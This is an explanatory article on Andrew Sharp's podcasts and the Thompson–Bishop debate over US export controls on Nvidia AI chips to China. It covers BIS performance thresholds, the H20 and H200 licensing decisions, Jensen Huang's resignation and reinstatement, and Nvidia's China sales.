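# Andrew Sharp on US chip export controls and Nvidia's business in China

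## Who Andrew Sharp is, and the chip rules he discusses

Andrew Sharp is an American writer and podcast host who lives in Washington, D.C. He presents two weekly shows about technology and China: *Sharp Tech*, with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, and *Sharp China*, with the China specialist Bill Bishop. On both, he regularly discusses how far the United States should limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, especially those made by Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run most large AI systems. Thompson and Bishop disagree about this, and Sharp has been questioning both men since 2022.

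Sharp covered basketball before he turned to chip controls. He writes in *About Andrew Sharp* that he began his career at the sports network SB Nation, moved to Grantland, ESPN's site for long-form sports writing, and then covered the NBA for Sports Illustrated for four years. He joined Sports Illustrated about three months after ESPN shut Grantland down, according to Awful Announcing's *Andrew Sharp Is the Latest Former Grantland Staffer to Join SI*. While at the magazine, he attended law school at Georgetown. He practised law in Washington for two years before returning to journalism in 2022 to host *Sharp Tech*. *Sharp China* followed shortly afterwards, and later a basketball show, *Greatest of All Talk*.

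Sharp owns no individual stocks, only index funds. He discloses that members of his family have invested in a critical minerals business and that he has advised them on geopolitics and strategy. China restricts critical minerals in its trade disputes with Washington, so these ties are relevant to his China coverage, though not directly to chips.

Thompson has written Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the business and strategy of technology, for more than twelve years. He has interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, several times. Bishop writes Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics and policy. In 2023 Thompson interviewed Bishop and Sharp together to mark a year of *Sharp China*, and Stratechery listed "the chip ban" among the topics.

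In October 2025 Sharp returned to regular writing with *Sharp Text*, a site that publishes one article a week on basketball, technology or US-China relations. A week after the launch, Stratechery's *The Cost of Resiliency* announced an email edition. The podcasts come with a paid Stratechery subscription, and non-subscribers can hear only selected parts, such as a *Sharp Tech* segment about Netflix that Stratechery made free that month. Sharp also writes short signed notes in Stratechery's weekly round-up.

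### The first two rounds of controls

The chip controls date from October 7, 2022, and were issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090, which covers high-performance chips, to the BIS list of controlled goods. A companion entry covers computers that contain those chips. Anyone shipping these goods to China needs a licence. BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

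BIS justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so BIS extended its jurisdiction beyond US exports to certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, software or tools.

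In 2022 the rules controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-centre chip, met both. So Nvidia made the A800, an A100 with the same computing power but with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same to the newer H100 and sold the result as the H800. Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together and have to keep exchanging results.

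A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link-speed test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, rewrote the 3A090 entry around computing power alone. That put both the A800 and the H800 under control. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

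Buyers can get around a limit on computing power per chip by buying many small chips that together match one big one. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the 2023 changes as a response to this workaround. BIS added a second measure, performance density, to cover chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small piece of silicon.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits under these limits. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, but Nvidia cut its computing power by more than four-fifths. Nvidia kept the fast links, since the 2023 rule no longer counted them. The rule didn't count memory either, and Nvidia gave the chip 96 gigabytes, more than the standard H100 has. The H20 is weak for training a large model but much more useful for running an existing one, which often depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory than on how fast it multiplies.

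### Scoring the H20 and the H200

Total processing performance, the measure BIS adopted in 2023, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Chips usually run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the product tends to be the same for both. When the values differ, BIS uses the highest. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres.

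The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restates the limits in force since 2023. The stricter category, 3A090.a, takes in any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and any chip that scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. A milder category, 3A090.b, sits below it and has two ways in:

- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
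- a score of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters could send chips in the milder category to China after notifying BIS and giving it the chance to object.

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 296 by 8 gives 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. The chip's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore falls outside both categories, and under the 2023 rule Nvidia could ship it to China without a licence under 3A090.

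The H200 is a Hopper chip too, but Nvidia did not design it for China, and it runs at full power with 141 gigabytes of memory. It performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832, or 3.3 times the 4,800 limit.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Position under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
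| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Just over the 4,800 limit |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below both categories |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.3 times the 4,800 limit |

On these figures the H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. People often quote a gap of 13 times, which appears to come from comparing an H200 speed that includes "sparsity" with an H20 speed that doesn't. Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion operations a second with sparsity, which is 13.4 times the usual H20 figure without it.

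BIS counts speed without sparsity. Its 2026 rule names the H200 as an example of a chip that scores below 21,000, which is true only if sparsity is excluded. The H200 scores 15,832 without sparsity and 31,664 with it.

### The AI diffusion rule

BIS kept adding to the controls through 2024. In December it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which took effect on January 13, 2025, with compliance due from May 15. Earlier controls had targeted particular countries of concern. The new rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions that depended on the destination.

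Eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, got the easiest terms. Companies from these places could buy chips for use there without a licence as long as they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders. The rule left existing restrictions in place for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

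Every other country fell in between, including India, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states. The Bureau of Industry and Security capped licensed chips for each of these countries at a cumulative 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, equivalent to just under 50,000 H200s. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its cap raised to at most double. Small orders had a separate allowance of 26.9 million points per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H200s.

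Larger buyers in the middle group could apply to be vetted. A data-centre company that met BIS's security conditions could hold up to 633 million points in each country at the start of 2025, rising to about 5.1 billion (about 320,000 H200s) in 2027. These chips did not count against the country's ceiling. BIS set the limits to keep such companies about a year behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

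Companies from the United States and the partner countries could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. An approved company could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside this group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted models whose weights the developer had published.

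Almost none of this was put into practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it later, and not enforce it in the meantime. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS also warned companies in the announcement that using certain Huawei Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, could violate US export controls.

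But the announcement did not repeal the regulation, which stayed on the books for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, in November 2025 to decide whether the press release counted as a rule.

### From the H20 ban to H200 licences

In April 2025, a month before it dropped the diffusion rule, the Trump administration told Nvidia directly, without publishing a new regulation, that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The chip's score had not changed, but the new requirement was based on its memory and link speeds, which Nvidia had been free to leave high.

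In *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (Thompson, 2025), recorded in Taiwan that May, Huang estimated the cost at $5.5 billion in written-off inventory and $15 billion in forgone sales. The charge Nvidia booked for the quarter was smaller, at $4.5 billion. Huang also said that Nvidia could not respond with a weaker version because the H20 was already "the limit of what we can do to Hopper".

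The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would get licences for the H20. The terms became public in August. Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the China sales. Stratechery (2025) covered the plan in the week of August 11. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued on January 13, 2026 and effective two days later. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case,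 rather than presuming denial, for chips that score under 21,000 and read memory at under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips exceed these limits, so BIS still presumes denial for them.

An applicant must meet several conditions to get this treatment. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The seller may ship China and Macau at most half as many units of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

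Every shipment also has to pass through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from the batch. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the administration raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range in parallel with the rule. Because an H200 sent from Taiwan to China through an American laboratory is first imported into the United States, the government can collect its 25% then. Shipping directly from Taiwan does not get around the requirement, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes denial for exports to China from third countries.

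The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. Some exporters had doubted that exports to those operations needed licences, because BIS had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, which affected the same provisions. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that they do. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement to November 2023, before the diffusion rule existed.

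On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule in a regulation that also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the provisions that remain, including an exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers whose parent company is American.

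## The cases Ben Thompson and Bill Bishop put to him

Thompson wants the United States to let China buy Nvidia's best chips, mainly because of Taiwan. He made this argument in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* on February 25, 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released AI models that competed with most American ones despite the chip controls. Thompson, who has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, warned that he found parts of his own proposal distasteful or "even downright dangerous".

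### Taiwan and the cost of a war

TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips and the AI chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Its research division and most advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Thompson expects that a war over the island would destroy the factories. He argues that as long as China also needs TSMC's chips, it has "a powerful incentive to leave Taiwan alone".

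He thinks the other deterrents have weakened. The military balance has shifted from Taiwan's favour to China's. Since the war in Ukraine began, China has built up overland supplies of oil and food from Russia, while the United States has run down its own resources. America has also lost much of the manufacturing it would need to fight a long war. All this makes TSMC a more important deterrent.

Thompson thinks the chip controls remove that reason. In 2018, when Washington acted against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, he predicted that China would invest more in its own chips in response. In 2020, after the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, he warned that this reduced TSMC's value as a deterrent. By 2025 he thought China was learning to manage without TSMC, while the American AI industry depended on it completely.

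The argument is also about timing. China's advantages over Taiwan and the United States grow every year, so Beijing has had good reason to wait. But waiting becomes the riskier choice if America is about to develop AI that matters in war, China can't get the chips to do the same, and the factories that make those chips are a short distance off the Chinese coast. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), an automated summary of his March 2026 appearance on the technology talk show TBPN, Thompson made the point again, saying that China might rationally prefer putting TSMC out of action to accepting permanent inferiority in AI.

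This is also Thompson's best reply to people who support the controls because they expect very powerful AI soon. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) treats Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as the leading example. If such AI is two or three years away, denying China chips now could greatly limit how much of it China can run, even if Chinese companies copy the models. But by Thompson's reasoning, that is when China would have the most to gain from attacking TSMC.

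The weakness of the deterrence argument is that Thompson infers it from incentives. He cites no Chinese official or document to show that the need for TSMC's chips has ever restrained Beijing. He also doesn't estimate how much that need would matter if China's leaders made a decision about Taiwan mainly on nationalist or military grounds.

### How a ban builds up Huawei

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a "7-nanometre" process that is several years behind TSMC's best. It prints the circuits on silicon with older Western lithography machines. Thompson doubts that SMIC can get much further until a Chinese supplier develops the more advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

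Thompson still thinks Ascend could become a serious competitor, particularly for running trained models. Memory often matters most for that work, as with the H20, and Huawei can improve it without a better manufacturing process. China can also make up for inefficient chips by using more of them and building the power stations to run them. And the controls give its very capable software companies a strong motive to make Huawei's hardware work. Thompson thinks it is reasonable to see DeepSeek's efficiency gains as a product of the ban.

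In spring 2025 Thompson applied this reasoning to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a supercomputer of 384 Ascend chips. He judged it bigger, more power-hungry and less reliable than Nvidia's equivalent, and almost certainly much more expensive to make. He wrote that nobody with a free choice would buy it, but that the controls had taken that choice away from Chinese companies. American data centre operators are short of electricity, so they want the most computing from each megawatt, while China has electricity to spare but is short of chips. Thompson quoted this passage in *AI on the Ballot* (2026), an essay on that November's midterm elections, and added that China's advantage in power might become insurmountable once it can make leading-edge chips.

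### Sell the chips, withhold the machines

Thompson proposes that Washington let Chinese companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek buy top-of-the-line Nvidia chips, and let Huawei have its own designs made at TSMC. At the same time, Washington would close the loopholes in its controls on chipmaking equipment.

Huawei's founder has reportedly told Xi Jinping that the company does not need outside manufacturers. Thompson expects that Huawei would still order chips from TSMC if it could, because TSMC's chips are better and the gap is growing. Huawei would keep working with SMIC, but with smaller orders and less urgency. China would rely on Taiwan again, directly through Huawei's orders and indirectly through Nvidia's.

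Thompson accepts that a ban on chipmaking equipment could push China to build its own machines, just as a ban on chips could push it to make its own chips. He also accepts that Western equipment makers would lose Chinese revenue that they now spend on research. But SMIC's 7-nanometre line runs almost entirely on Western equipment, so he thinks a strict ban would badly damage China's chipmakers. Chinese companies could then buy good chips from Taiwan and would have little prospect of making their own. He called the existing equipment controls mostly a failure, and blamed exceptions that Washington had made because China is a large market for American toolmakers.

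He also proposed using the time this bought to reduce America's own dependence on Taiwan:

- The government would subsidise American factories for older kinds of chip, the sort that go into cars and refrigerators. Thompson thinks the United States would find these harder to replace than advanced chips, because Intel is only a few years behind TSMC at the leading edge but gave up its older factories long ago.
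- Intel would hand its processor design business to Broadcom or Qualcomm at a nominal price, in return for guaranteed orders for its factories. The government would then subsidise Nvidia to make chips at Intel. If Nvidia refused, the government would place a huge order for Intel's own AI chips.

Selling to China was therefore meant as a temporary concession to protect Taiwan until America had its own factories. When TSMC announced new American factories in March 2025, Thompson noted in Stratechery that the company had not specified dates or manufacturing processes, and he assumed that Taiwan was keeping its most advanced work at home. That August the US government took a stake in Intel. In Stratechery's *Intel and the Least Bad Option*, Thompson called this a terrible idea, but the least bad way to make Intel's manufacturing business viable.

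He was less certain about the policy than the article's tone suggests. His summary of a follow-up piece, also in Stratechery, begins "Ending the chip ban might be a mistake". The podcast spent 86 minutes on the article on February 27, 2025. The episode description, Sharp Tech's *AI Promises and Chip Precariousness* (2025), lists "various concerns" about both lifting the chip ban and tightening the equipment controls, without attributing them to Sharp or Thompson.

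### Nvidia's interest, and the H200

Nvidia wants the Chinese market partly for the revenue. Huang said in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year and that he expected it to grow by 50% a year. But Thompson had argued in his February Stratechery article that Nvidia was more worried about CUDA, its software platform for programming its chips. Developers who write programs for CUDA have to do a lot of work to switch to another company's hardware. A ban makes Chinese developers do that work to switch to Huawei, and every program they move makes Huawei's platform more useful to the next customer. Thompson wrote that America's interest lay in "Nvidia in control, not Huawei", and that the way to achieve this was to let the big Chinese companies buy the best chips.

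Six months later he discussed Nvidia's competitive "moats" and China in an update that Stratechery summarised as explaining "why Nvidia is so desperate to get back into China".

Thompson has since become less confident in CUDA. In *Obituaries*, published four days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Thompson (2026) gives several reasons why it protects Nvidia less than it used to. Most developers now build on top of AI models and never work directly with the chips underneath. Anthropic learned to run its models on Amazon's and Google's chips. And AI has become so good at writing software that he thinks any advantage based on software will eventually disappear. If he is right, selling Nvidia chips to China creates a weaker tie than he supposed in 2025, although China would still depend on Taiwan for the chips. He also criticized Nvidia for following the letter of the export controls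 but never the spirit.

Thompson has supported the direction of the Trump administration's decisions, but not always their terms. In August 2025 he called the plan to take a share of Nvidia's and AMD's China revenue "dubious" but wrote in Stratechery that overall policy was heading the right way. When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December, Thompson agreed outright. In Stratechery's *Trade*, he summarized the approval as effectively unwinding the Biden-era controls and as "a return to longstanding U.S. policy".

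The headline of that December update includes "The Sliding Scale", a term for Washington's approach to chip exports before October 2022. Under a sliding scale, China may buy chips that are some distance behind the best, and the limit rises as the best chips improve. The Biden rules fixed the limit so that the gap would widen with each new generation. Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, calls this approach "freeze-in-place" in *Back to the Future*, its analysis of the earlier H20 decision.

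The H200 approval gave Thompson only part of what he had asked for. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits, and Huawei still could not manufacture at TSMC, which was his most direct proposal for making China rely on Taiwan again.

### Bishop: Beijing will buy until it can stop

Bishop thinks people who hope to keep China dependent on Nvidia are focusing on the wrong decision-makers. In his August 28 newsletter, *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity* (Bishop, 2025), he grants that many Chinese companies want the best technology and would rather not rely on Huawei. But he notes that Alibaba did not want its regulatory crackdown either, and private tutoring companies did not want the government to destroy their industry. "Party and security forces matter more than market forces or corporate preferences," he writes.

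Xi stated the party's preference at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. He called on China to make breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, and to build an "independent, controllable" system of AI hardware and software. Bishop thinks too many people dismissed this. He found the same aim in the government's August 2025 "AI Plus" guidelines, which support domestic AI chips and the software for them.

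Bishop aimed his criticism most directly at Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. After the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. Bishop called this another variant of the "China Fantasy", a phrase usually applied to the old belief that trade would make China more liberal. He thought Lutnick had also strengthened the position of the security agencies, officials and companies, including Huawei and SMIC, that already wanted to get rid of Nvidia.

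Thompson's case is more careful than Lutnick's, but Bishop's objection applies to it too. Thompson expects Huawei and the big internet companies to choose better foreign chips if they can, and expects this to slow the push for Chinese chips. If Bishop is right, the urgency comes from the party leadership and will continue however many chips those companies import.

In the meantime, Bishop argues, the sales help China. He made this case on TBPN on August 15, 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025), another automated summary. He said H20s would keep Chinese AI companies competitive while Huawei caught up, whereas a ban would have let the American lead widen. Officials were already pressing companies to use Huawei's Ascend chips even when this delayed their models, and Huawei had reportedly sent engineers to help on site.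 Bishop saw this as a familiar approach for the party in strategic industries, accepting slower progress now for independence later.

Thompson concedes much of this, writing that lifting the ban "does, without question, unleash China in terms of AI". But he argues that DeepSeek's success had already cast doubt on whether the United States could cut China off from AI at all, and that succeeding would be dangerous for Taiwan. He wanted to make Taiwan indispensable to China only for the years it would take to build American factories, so his plan might still work if China bought Nvidia's chips only until it could replace them. The plan would fail if Beijing refused to become dependent even for that long, and Bishop's account of Xi's instructions suggests that it would refuse.

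Rhodium Group agrees with Thompson that the October 2022 controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. It also agrees with Bishop that the idea of keeping China dependent on American technology doesn't fit with what Beijing now wants. These points are compatible, because lifting the controls might not stop the drive even if the controls started it.

Some people suspected that Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases only to get a better chip out of Washington. Bishop disagreed, but said the resistance would prove to have been "more of a ploy" if Trump approved a modified version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, and Chinese companies bought it in bulk. If officials discouraged that chip too, he found it hard to see how Nvidia's sales to China could recover. Trump approved the older H200 instead. Much as Bishop had predicted, Beijing was reportedly preparing in July 2026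 to allow limited purchases of it, and *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who described the aim as temporary relief for companies short of chips to train models, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

### The missing security review

Bishop also objected to how the administration made the H20 decision. In his account, as TBPN Digest summarises it, the Biden administration drafted a ban on the H20 but never adopted it. Trump imposed one, then reversed himself after Huang appealed directly to him and to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. The decision bypassed the joint review that the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments normally conduct for sensitive exports, and the administration had already fired the staff who worked on export controls. Bishop estimated that Nvidia spent only about $1 million on conventional lobbying and relied mainly on Huang's personal access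 to top officials.

Bishop gave a second reason for Washington's change of direction in the same interview. China had restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and American industry needed them more than Washington had realised. The administration then shelved further chip controls it had been planning. So lobbying may explain why Nvidia got its licences, but not the wider pause. Bishop was speaking four months before the H200 approval, and his complaint was about the H20.

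### The February 2025 debate

Thompson and Bishop argued about the ban directly in February 2025, in an episode released on both *Sharp Tech* and Sinocism's *Sharp China*. The *Sharp China* notes list "an extended debate on the chip ban", including its long-term consequences and whether the United States could still change course. The two also discussed Xi's meeting that month with the heads of China's private technology companies, the outlook for Taiwan, and whether Trump wanted a deal with Beijing. The reading list on the *Sharp Tech* feed included Thompson's guide to DeepSeek and Bishop's newsletter on the meeting.

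Sharp hosts both shows, but the notes on both feeds name only Thompson and Bishop. The notes for an earlier joint episode, Sinocism's *A Sharp Tech and Sharp China Crossover on the Chip Ban* from November 2023, list all three men. Sharp may still have moderated the 2025 debate, since podcast notes often leave out the regular host. But its notes don't confirm that he took part, and they don't mention his position on the ban.

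## What Sharp himself has said and written

Sharp's views on the chip controls are harder to establish than Thompson's or Bishop's. He discusses the controls mostly as a host, on shows for paying subscribers, and the episode descriptions list topics but not who argued what. An early example is Thompson's 2023 interview with him and Bishop. Stratechery's one-line summary lists the chip ban, AI in China, TikTok and Xi Jinping's meeting with Joe Biden in San Francisco, which took place the same week the second round of controls came into force. The summary includes no opinion on the controls from any of the three men.

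### Sharp China and the signed notes

Sharp and Bishop discussed the H20 restriction on *Sharp China* in April 2025, two weeks after "Liberation Day", when President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. By then the tariff on Chinese goods stood at 145%. According to Sinocism's notes, they discussed reports that the administration planned to isolate China and signs that Beijing might negotiate. They then turned to the H20, Jensen Huang's appearance in Beijing with vice-premier He Lifeng, and "questions for the future of Nvidia". They also covered China's new restrictions on rare earth exports, which Bishop later gave as one reason Washington shelved further chip controls. The notes don't include Sharp's answers to any of these questions.

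*Sharp China* also covered later policy changes, with episodes on the reversal of the H20 ban in July 2025, Beijing's warnings to buyers in August, the failed push to sell Blackwell chips in November and the H200 approval in December. The August episode was free.

Sharp's signed notes are better evidence of what he thinks, though they are short and mainly recommend podcasts. Two appear in a weekly round-up that Thompson and Sharp sent to Stratechery subscribers in March 2026, one about Nvidia and the other about China. Neither gives an opinion on the chip controls.

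In the Nvidia note, Sharp recommended an episode of *Dithering*, the podcast Thompson makes with the Apple writer John Gruber, about that week's Nvidia conference. Sharp thought Huang had presented "a near-perfect inversion" of what he was saying a year earlier about inference, the work of running a trained model. Elsewhere in the round-up, Thompson writes that Nvidia was now selling several kinds of processor instead of concentrating on one. Sharp thought this change of strategy was important and easy to miss. He also pointed readers to Thompson's new interview with Huang, which covered Huang's dealings with China and Washington.

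The China note is about a trip to Beijing that Trump had planned for March 31 and then delayed because of the war in Iran. Sharp writes that both governments were "likely relieved", although he is describing a conversation with Bishop and the judgement may be Bishop's. He also mentions that US intelligence agencies had softened their assessment of the threat to Taiwan. This is relevant to Thompson's argument that selling chips to China would help deter an attack on the island, but Sharp doesn't make that connection in the note.

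*Sharp China* was still covering export controls that autumn. The title of its October 21 episode, advertised on the same page as Thompson's announcement *Presented by Stripe* (2026), includes "New Export Controls in Multiple Sectors" and "OpenAI and Nvidia Chips".

### Huang's resignation

Three weeks later, on November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*). According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, he left amid reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative.

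Sharp published an essay that day, "Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose". A reader can't tell from the title alone whom Sharp expected Huang to lose to or what Sharp thinks of the chip controls.

Thompson published "Obituaries" four days later. He treats the affairs as only the nominal reason for the resignation, and traces the real one to 2022. For years Nvidia had no presence in Washington or Beijing, and the first chip controls took it by surprise. It immediately released the A800, a version of the A100 modified for China. Thompson thinks this set the pattern for what followed, as Huang strenuously disagreed with each version of the controls and Nvidia did the minimum the law required. By then people in power regarded Nvidia as a defence contractor, and Huang "never adjusted" to that.

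Thompson suspects that Nvidia took the same approach to companies in Singapore that were allegedly fronts for Chinese buyers. He notes that moving Nvidia's chips into China was illegal, but that Chinese companies could at the time legally rent them in data centres elsewhere, which supporters of the controls wanted to stop. His example is Megaspeed, a company officially in the rental business whose executive was one of the women in the reports about Huang.

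The first part of this account is well supported, since Nvidia clearly designed both the A800 and the H20 to fit just inside the rules. But that was legal, and BIS could respond by changing the rules, as it did in 2023. Poor oversight of buyers who smuggled chips would be more serious, but Thompson says only that it is likely and cites what he calls "whispers". In his account of the resignation, he also doesn't identify any official who wanted Huang out because of his attitude to the controls.

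Thompson had argued for letting China buy Nvidia's best chips, so he was criticizing how Huang dealt with Washington more than the policy Huang wanted. He also thought the resignation would hurt Nvidia. In his account, Huang had personally persuaded reluctant Asian suppliers that the AI boom was real and had secured most of their output for Nvidia.

On November 18, Thompson (2026) wrote in *Nvidia Earnings; Office Convergence; OS Wars, AI Edition* that Nvidia's latest results suggested why Huang "probably isn't coming back".

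### Huang's return

Huang returned as CEO five days later. On Sunday, November 22, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate him, and the board voted unanimously to do so the next day. Orton writes that the vote followed an assessment involving senior US officials. The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026) also reports that Nvidia acknowledged input from "senior levels" of the government. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law and did not consider his return a security risk.

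Thompson's prediction was wrong, but the return fits part of his explanation. Companies don't normally involve the government in choosing a chief executive, and Nvidia's decision to do so supports his claim that Washington sees the company as something like a defence contractor. His claim that Huang fell because he resisted the controls now looks weaker, since Trump asked for him back. It could still be partly right if other officials objected to Huang's conduct more than Trump, who had relaxed the controls himself.

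Trump also wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with the export controls. The findings could show whether Thompson was right about Nvidia's oversight of buyers. Sharp's essay came out eleven days before the reinstatement, so it could not cover Huang's return or Trump's part in it.

Huang then had to answer questions in Congress. He met House members privately on December 1, before a public hearing on December 3, according to *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (Sullivan and Finer, 2026). Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, and Jon Finer was his deputy. The producer introducing their podcast says Huang was fired, but Nvidia had announced that he resigned.

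## The disputed claims and what has happened since

Since Thompson and Bishop debated the chip ban in February 2025, Washington has blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again, and then approved sales of the much more powerful H200. China's response gives fairly good evidence on one claim the two men dispute, that sales keep China dependent on Nvidia. It is harder to tell whether the controls hold back Chinese AI and whether Washington can enforce them. There is almost no evidence on whether the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely.

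### Dependence on Nvidia

Washington has reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia twice, and Nvidia's sales there stayed small both times. If selling chips gets Chinese developers "addicted", as Lutnick hoped, those sales should have recovered.

In July 2025, the month the administration agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's survey of Chinese commentary, describes warnings in state media that foreign chips could contain hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. In the quarter to October 2025, it sold only about $50 million of H20s. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors that large orders had never come through, and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

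The H200 sold better, but only for one quarter. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs BIS, said in mid-July that deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

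Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter to October 25, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. A full year at that rate would total less than $10 billion, compared with the $50 billion opportunity Huang described in 2025.

On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Caixin saw the managers who took over when Huang resigned as more cautious about China.

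Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle before that. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the US had presumably already approved these shipments. Chinese officials had let some chips through, and one source said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

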